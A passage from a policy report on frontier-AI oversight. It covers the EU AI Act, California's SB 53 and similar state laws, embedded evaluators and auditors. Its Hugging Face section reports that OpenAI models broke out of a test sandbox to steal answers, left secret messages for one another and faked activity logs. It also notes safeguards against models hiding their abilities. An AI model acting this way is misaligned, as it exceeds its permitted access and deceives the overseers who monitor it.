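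A third and more promising answer is that a company with a model on the European market must assess and mitigate the systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use. If the models that escaped were versions of one already on sale, or if the company later released them, the escape is evidence of how well the company controls the product that Europeans now use. The recital on research supports this, because it provides that a developer must comply with the Act once it places the model on the market. On this reading, the Commission would examine whether a company whose models had escaped had good grounds for judging the risk of loss of control acceptable when it released its next model, rather than punish the escape itself.

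OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. This suggests the company thought the duty to report incidents might apply, but it doesn't establish that the duty did apply, because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious company would probably report an incident even if its lawyers expected to win the argument about the exemption.

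The answer also affects how early the Commission could act on a future model. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission could not use its powers until day 120 on the timeline above, even though the model had escaped on day 60. The developer would still have to assess the loss-of-control risk before putting the model on the market, but it would make that assessment itself.

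### Where the Act does require an outside certificate

The Act does require someone outside the company to approve a small group of AI systems before release. These are "high-risk" systems, such as certain face-recognition tools and AI in medical devices, which the Act defines by their purpose rather than by the underlying model's capability.

A company that wants to sell software for recognising people's faces at a distance must go to a notified body if it has not fully applied the official technical standards, or if none exist. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. It examines the company's quality controls and technical file, and can demand the training data and, if other checks are not enough, access to the trained model. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. The company may not sell the system without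 the certificate, which the body can later suspend or withdraw.

Article 9 of the high-risk rules also requires the provider to reduce risks until it judges both the risk left from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The provider must document this work in the technical file that the body examines. The equivalent article for general-purpose models requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but only the voluntary Code requires it to reduce them to an acceptable level.

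Many AI systems classed as "high-risk" need no outside check. A company can check its own face-recognition software if it fully applies the official standards. For most other listed uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit, the company always checks itself. AI in a medical device goes through the EU's existing approval process for devices, which involves a notified body for many of them.

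None of these rules applied yet in December 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

From late 2027, a face-recognition tool may need an outside certificate, while a general-purpose model will not, even if it could help someone make a chemical weapon. This is because the law grew out of EU product safety rules, which work by comparing a product with a standard for its purpose. Engineers can specify how accurate a face-recognition tool should be, but they have no agreed equivalent for a model that drafts letters for one user and searches for software flaws for another. If a hospital-software company builds a diagnostic tool on such a model, a notified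 body may certify the tool, but its certificate would not cover the model's other uses.

Where the Act requires a notified body's consent, the company still accepts the remaining risk. It signs a declaration that its system meets the requirements, and so assumes responsibility for compliance.

### Is the power to recall as good as a veto?

There is a reasonable argument that the Act makes the Commission an approver. A company has good reason not to launch a model over the Commission's clear objection, because the Commission can order the model off the market. The company would then lose its European customers and might also be fined. The Commission learns about the model early, reads the company's framework before release and talks to the company's staff. The White House got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 without a public legal order, so a regulator with published powers and the threat of fines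 should be able to obtain at least as much.

This deterrent depends on how likely the company thinks the Commission is to act. Suppose a developer with €40 billion in annual turnover would earn an extra €200 million by launching before a safeguard is ready. The largest possible fine is 3% of €40 billion, or €1.2 billion. If the fine were the only cost, launching early would raise expected profit as long as the chance of the maximum fine was below one in six. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, but that threat would deter the company only if it believed the Commission would take a popular product away from millions of Europeans.

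The Commission also needs enough staff to notice the problem. Christoph describes the unit that supervises systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. A veto that depends on an overstretched office finding the problem in a report in time is weaker than one that keeps the product off the market until the office has finished its review.

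Even with a strong deterrent, the Commission's inaction on a new model would not mean that it had accepted the model. Its officials may have read the report and been satisfied, found it worrying and started a confidential dialogue, lacked an expert in the subject, or not yet opened the file. A customer who sees the model still on sale cannot tell which. The Commission does not publish decisions to leave a model alone, so no official can be questioned about one.

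The Act contains one procedure through which the Commission could come close to accepting a model's remaining risk. If a provider offers to add safeguards during a dialogue about possible measures, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that "there are no further grounds for action". That would be a recorded decision, by an outside body with the power to refuse, that the safeguards were enough for a particular systemic risk. The decision would close the case without making the Commission answerable for any harm the safeguards failed to prevent. The procedure also begins only after a model has caused concern, so it would not apply to most releases.

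The Commission's recall power is therefore close to a power of refusal, at least over hosted models. But it does not require the Commission's consent before release or provide a named acceptor, so a developer cannot honestly advertise a model as "approved under the AI Act" just because the Commission has not recalled it.

### The five questions applied to the AI Act

A frontier developer must notify the Commission about its model but can release it without the Commission's consent or a reply. By contrast, the few high-risk systems that need a notified body's certificate will have to obtain it before release.

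The Commission has stronger legal rights to evidence than any other government body considered so far, except a military buyer. It can obtain the unredacted framework and model report, demand more documents and inspect the model's internals. But the full report may arrive after release, and the AI Office normally has to find the first documents insufficient, or suspect a systemic risk, before it evaluates a model.

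Legislators and companies each set part of the standard. Legislators wrote the duty to mitigate systemic risk, and the Commission can challenge a company that mitigates too little. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and a company that has not signed the Code need not use the Code's acceptance process.

The Commission has a qualified power of refusal, because it can impose conditions on a model after release and enforce them with fines. It had not publicly used this power against a frontier model by 6 December 2026.

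Nobody at the Commission accepts the remaining risk. To find out who accepted it for a model on sale in Europe, a reader can look in the developer's framework for the people responsible for systemic risk, then ask the company which of them made the decision for that release.

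## Whether California's SB 53 and similar state laws create an approver

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first US state law on frontier models. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. It does not require the state to approve a model before release. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

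### Which developers and which harms

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's. By the same rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just qualify (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26).

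The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue could train the world's most capable model and have to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The start-up would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

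A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
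- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves a gap. If a criminal directs a model step by step in an attack on a hospital's computers, a human is overseeing the model's conduct, so the attack probably falls outside the definition, no matter how many patients die.

The Act also excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same dangerous answers. The Act is stricter here than some companies' own frameworks, which let a competitor's release affect how much risk is acceptable.

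### What developers have to do

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and how the company reviews the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The Act does not specify what the approach should be. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

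The second duty is to post a transparency report on the developer's website "before, or concurrently with" deploying each new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Giving a few selected customers access to a model counts as deployment, but giving an institute such as AISI access for testing does not.

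Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company tells Cal OES in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. This is the only duty in the Act that gives the state regular information about models before release.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

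Developers may not retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that these rules matter because state authorities will have to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether companies comply.

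SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. An engineer outside the safety team who thinks a release is dangerous but lawful may have much weaker protection.

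A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and a smaller share for bigger ones, whereas the EU's maximum fine rises with turnover. In the earlier example, the company that gains $200 million by releasing a model early would need to incur 200 maximum penalties to lose that gain.

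### Can a developer release a model that it calls dangerous?

SB 53 contains no waiting period, and a developer can publish its transparency report at the same moment as the model. Suppose a large developer publishes a report estimating a 1 in 100 chance that its new model will contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people. If the developer's framework permits release at that level of risk, the release complies with SB 53.

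If the framework forbids a release, going ahead would break the law, but the developer wrote the framework and can change it. Because the Act allows 30 days to publish a change, a company could apparently loosen a rule, release the model the next day and publish the new rule four weeks later.

The developer would face greater legal risk if it had estimated 1 in 100 internally and published the word "negligible". The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 therefore penalises a developer for hiding a danger or breaking its own rules, but lets the developer decide how much danger is acceptable. For example, the Act gave California no power to delay OpenAI's release of Astra in September.

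Other laws still apply, and people harmed by a model can sue. The legislature also states in the Act's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but these findings impose no duty.

### Filings and alleged breaches in the first year

Cal OES has a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The Act exempts these filings from California's public records law, so the public cannot use them to find out how well the system works. Cal OES must produce annual reports on incidents from 1 January 2027, but these will contain only anonymised totals. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53",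 according to Mission Local.

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the framework's "High" level for cyber risk, at which the framework called for protections against a model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place.

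OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. A company accused of breaking its own rules can therefore defend itself by explaining what it meant by them. A court might reject that defense, but the Attorney General would first have to decide that a penalty of at most $1 million per violation justified bringing a case.

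### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to steal the answers to a hacking test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require physical injury, death or catastrophic harm. Even the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if someone is hurt as a result. The Hugging Face attack injured no one, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

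The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exclusion for such evaluations as covering OpenAI's test.

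That reading is open to question. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and KQED itself reports that nobody told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. Mission Local's account of the investigation says the models left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like the fourth kind of incident. Cal OES had given its view at least two weeks before the investigation was published. An official could still reasonably conclude that models cheating on a test had not shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

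The episode exposed a weakness in a law meant to produce evidence. OpenAI decided how much to disclose and which outsiders could investigate, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Mission Local adds that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by models from Anthropic and Meta. A Cal OES spokesperson told the outlet that the law was never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit may be sensible for incidents such as a stolen laptop, but the OpenAI episode was the kind of loss of control that the Act's findings describe as a concern.

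### The state goes to court

Attorneys general from several states, including Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI about the attack on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

On 16 November Rob Bonta, the state's Attorney General, sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta also calls the company a "public nuisance" in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A nuisance claim does not depend on whether OpenAI owed Cal OES an incident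 report, so it avoids the gap in SB 53's definitions.

The complaint also bears on whether California can check what companies tell it. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. If it is true, the attorney general still lacked a full list of incidents four months after the attack, despite having legal powers to demand one. Cal OES is in a weaker position, because SB 53 lets it review the reports it receives but gives it no right to inspect or test a model.

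*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published six days before the suit, reached a similar conclusion about what the state needs. It supports SB 53 as "a critical first step" but says California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the approach behind the law, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify the claims. In the law's first year, California had the disclosure rules in place but little of the verification.

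The state may be building some of that capacity. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since moved to Cal OES, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

### The release ban that California and New York dropped

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a stronger standard in California. It would have prohibited developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It would also have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down.

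Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened the group of experts that wrote the California report, and a year later signed SB 53 without the ban, the audits or the shutdown requirement. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the new bill too.

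State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna argued for federal regulation. OpenAI's leaders also opposed SB 1047, but after the summer's incidents they called for a stronger SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed this prohibition and, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports, replaced much of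 the act's text with text from California's law.

The amended Act gives a regulator more power than SB 53 does. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Act grants the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. Davis Polk notes that a new office in the department will administer the Act and that developers will send their incident reports to the department. The department could perhaps use its rules to require fuller risk assessments. It would find it harder to require developers to get its consent for each release, because a regulator normally cannot add a licensing scheme that the legislature left out.

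Illinois went furthest on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Capitol News Illinois reports that New York also requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, but DLA Piper (2026) treats the three laws as very similar, with the audit provisions as the prominent exception.

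| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk? | Yes | No | No, dropped by amendment | No |
| Compulsory outside audit? | Yearly | No | No, though one report mentions a single audit | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
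| State consent before release? | No | No | No | No |

Neither feature would have created an approving authority. Under a ban on unreasonable risk, the developer decides first whether the risk is reasonable, and a court may disagree later. But the court would apply a standard the developer had not written, which is the main thing the enacted laws lack. "Unreasonable" is vague, so a company could not be sure before release how a judge would apply it. But courts routinely apply the same word in ordinary negligence cases, and a careful developer would have had a reason to get outside advice before a risky launch.

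The Illinois audit sets a more precise test than the ban did, but a narrower one. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the framework the developer wrote. A developer whose framework allows a 1 in 100 chance of disaster can take that chance and pass the audit. The audit is also annual rather than timed to each release, so a company that releases a model every two months would release six models for each audit. Only the Illinois Attorney General can seek penalties, which Latham & Watkins gives as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

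### Does publication make the developer answerable?

The best argument for these laws is that they make developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding. Senator Wiener's office argued that SB 53 would do this and so hold all the companies to account on equal terms. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework mostly risked embarrassment, but now the Attorney General can sue it. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also showed that a small watchdog group can find a possible violation by comparing two public documents, without a state inspection.

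Publication should also help plaintiffs in other lawsuits. A company that has described a danger in a transparency report would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen it. California argues along these lines in its case against OpenAI, alleging that the company tested models "it knew to be dangerous" and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". Customers, such as banks, can also buy from another company if they dislike a model's risk report, but people who never bought the model have no such choice.

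These consequences also give developers a reason to publish less. A numerical limit such as xAI's is easier to enforce than OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. The Act penalises breaches of either but does not reward clarity, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks should contain. Without a minimum, the duty to comply could weaken as companies learn to word their frameworks vaguely.

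SB 53 does not require a company to publish even its own acceptance of a model's risk. The framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model, but the transparency report does not have to name the person who made the decision, give the overall residual risk or state that anyone found it acceptable. SB 53 would therefore not make OpenAI fill in those blanks in the military-style record for GPT-6 Astra.

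A legislature could easily fix this by adding one line to the list of required contents, requiring the name of the executive who accepted the remaining risk, the date of acceptance, and a short description of that risk.

### The five questions applied to state law

None of the three state laws requires a developer to get a state official's approval before releasing a frontier model. Congress can also override these laws, so even the duties they now impose may not last.

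California receives some evidence, mostly in summaries that the developer writes. The Attorney General can demand more during an investigation, though the dispute with OpenAI suggests this is slow. In Illinois, an independent auditor will examine large developers' compliance starting in 2028.

The developer sets the standard for acceptable risk. The thresholds in California's SB 53, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, define which risks the developer has to discuss, but they don't prevent it from selling a model that exceeds them.

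The states can penalise a developer but cannot refuse permission for a release. A court could come closer to that power in California's nuisance case against OpenAI, because judges can order a defendant to stop creating a nuisance. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, and only after a judge had found that its conduct was already endangering the public.

Cal OES does not accept the remaining risk by receiving a summary, nor does the Attorney General by choosing not to sue. Under SB 53, a reader examining a particular release can expect to find the company's framework and a transparency report. If the company changed the framework shortly before the release, its published reasons may explain why a risk that was too high under the old version became acceptable under the new one.

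## Whether outside auditors, evaluators and insurers accept the risk

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic have already let private organisations examine their safety work, and six companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Companies do not need approval from any of these outsiders to release a model.

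An evaluator tests a model to find out what it can do or tends to do. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard, such as the company's own safety framework. An insurer charges a premium and promises to pay part of the financial loss if something goes wrong. A law or contract could bar a release until any one of them agreed to it. A bank, for instance, could refuse to buy a model until an auditor had certified it, but that condition would apply only to the bank's own purchase.

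People often call evaluators "auditors", but METR, the nonprofit with the deepest access to Anthropic, has rejected the label. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

### METR's access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. METR's team had started by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

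Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which Anthropic cannot veto. It can, however, require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed.

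On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study, a broader right than it had described three weeks earlier. The study says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the details could help other developers move faster.

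That is a fair concern, particularly if faster progress is itself part of the danger. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where another expert might have disagreed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge of employee-like access in September. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The table draws on the parties' announcements, some of which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

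| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its behaviour | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
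| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own software | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

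OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove the confidential evidence behind the finding. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

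Critics think the access is far less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

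Developers have a security reason to limit outside evaluators' access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If it found that an unreleased model deceives its users, the public could not learn this from Transluce in time to object to the release.

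Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, however, go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions there. Because the board can reverse a release decision, this is the clearest way any of the four assessors could affect one. But the directors would still make the decision. None of the four agreements lets an assessor stop a release, and METR can't stop one at Anthropic either.

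### Most of this work is not about a particular release

Evaluators increasingly study the company rather than the product. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which developers shared their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of releases. This makes sense because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer uses it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But a thorough assessment may therefore contain nothing about the model a hospital or bank is considering buying.

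METR tests some models before release. It published a summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI's limited release began, and one on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report came out on 20 October and 5 November, so Anthropic did not wait for them to be published before relying on the report. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside evaluations "supplement" those the company carries out under its Preparedness Framework.

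### Who pays the assessor, and who can dismiss it?

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, and AI companies have given it free access to their models.

Money can also reach an evaluator indirectly. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the organization received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. Because the larger share came from people with a stake in OpenAI's main competitor, any bias might make Transluce harsher on OpenAI. The policy requires Transluce to disclose such funding with its results and to exclude anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's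 systems.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would fail the independence test that accountants have to meet. It quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure does not remove the ties. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which is harder to answer.

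Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison helps show that payment is only part of the problem. American national banks pay fees that fund their federal regulator, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, and the regulator can order it to change its conduct. Anthropic, however, could end METR's access, and METR could only tell the public.

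The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) let some factories choose and pay their own auditors, as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors chosen by the factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

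The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the rechecks. It still suggests that having all developers pay into a central fund, with an independent body choosing the evaluator, would be better than letting each developer pick its own. Developers could set up such a fund without a new law. The rechecks would be harder to copy, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, whereas an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke against a legal limit.

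### What the White House commitment requires

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it has four points. In outline, the companies promised:

- controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models;
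- staff with enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems;
- assessment by independent outsiders;
- an independent board committee to review progress.

President Trump called the promises "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce them, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described them as "a start".

The original text set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

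| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

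The last promise, to hold the meeting, is the weakest because the companies only "will aim to" do so, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model the next day and receive its first audit report in the summer without missing a deadline.

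The December statement assigns the auditor to monitor "model safety" but sets no standard for it. It also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see or whether anyone will publish the results. Anthropic describes the September pledge as a commitment to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so METR may qualify. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Both companies might therefore meet the deadline without hiring anyone new.

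The gap is partly scientific. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or disprove. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. An auditor could still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests its framework requires and whether the person who approved a release saw the results.

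A company that misses a date faces no stated penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", though Semafor also thought the meeting added weight to it. The White House could still show its displeasure, and after the export controls in June every developer would take that possibility into account. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might break laws against deceiving customers or investors, but one that openly admitted it was late probably would not.

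### How private certificates gained force elsewhere

A law can give a private firm the power to refuse approval, as US law does with company accounts. A company publicly traded in the United States must file independently audited annual accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept accounts that the auditor considers misleading. An auditor's refusal can therefore keep a company from raising money from the public.

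The company still chooses and pays the auditor, and this arrangement has failed badly. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring them. The lead partner on an audit must also step aside after five years.

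Even with these powers, the auditor does not accept the risks of the business. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Under the same 2002 law, the chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Under a similar arrangement for AI, an auditor would confirm that a risk report was accurate and complete, and a named executive would sign to accept the risk.

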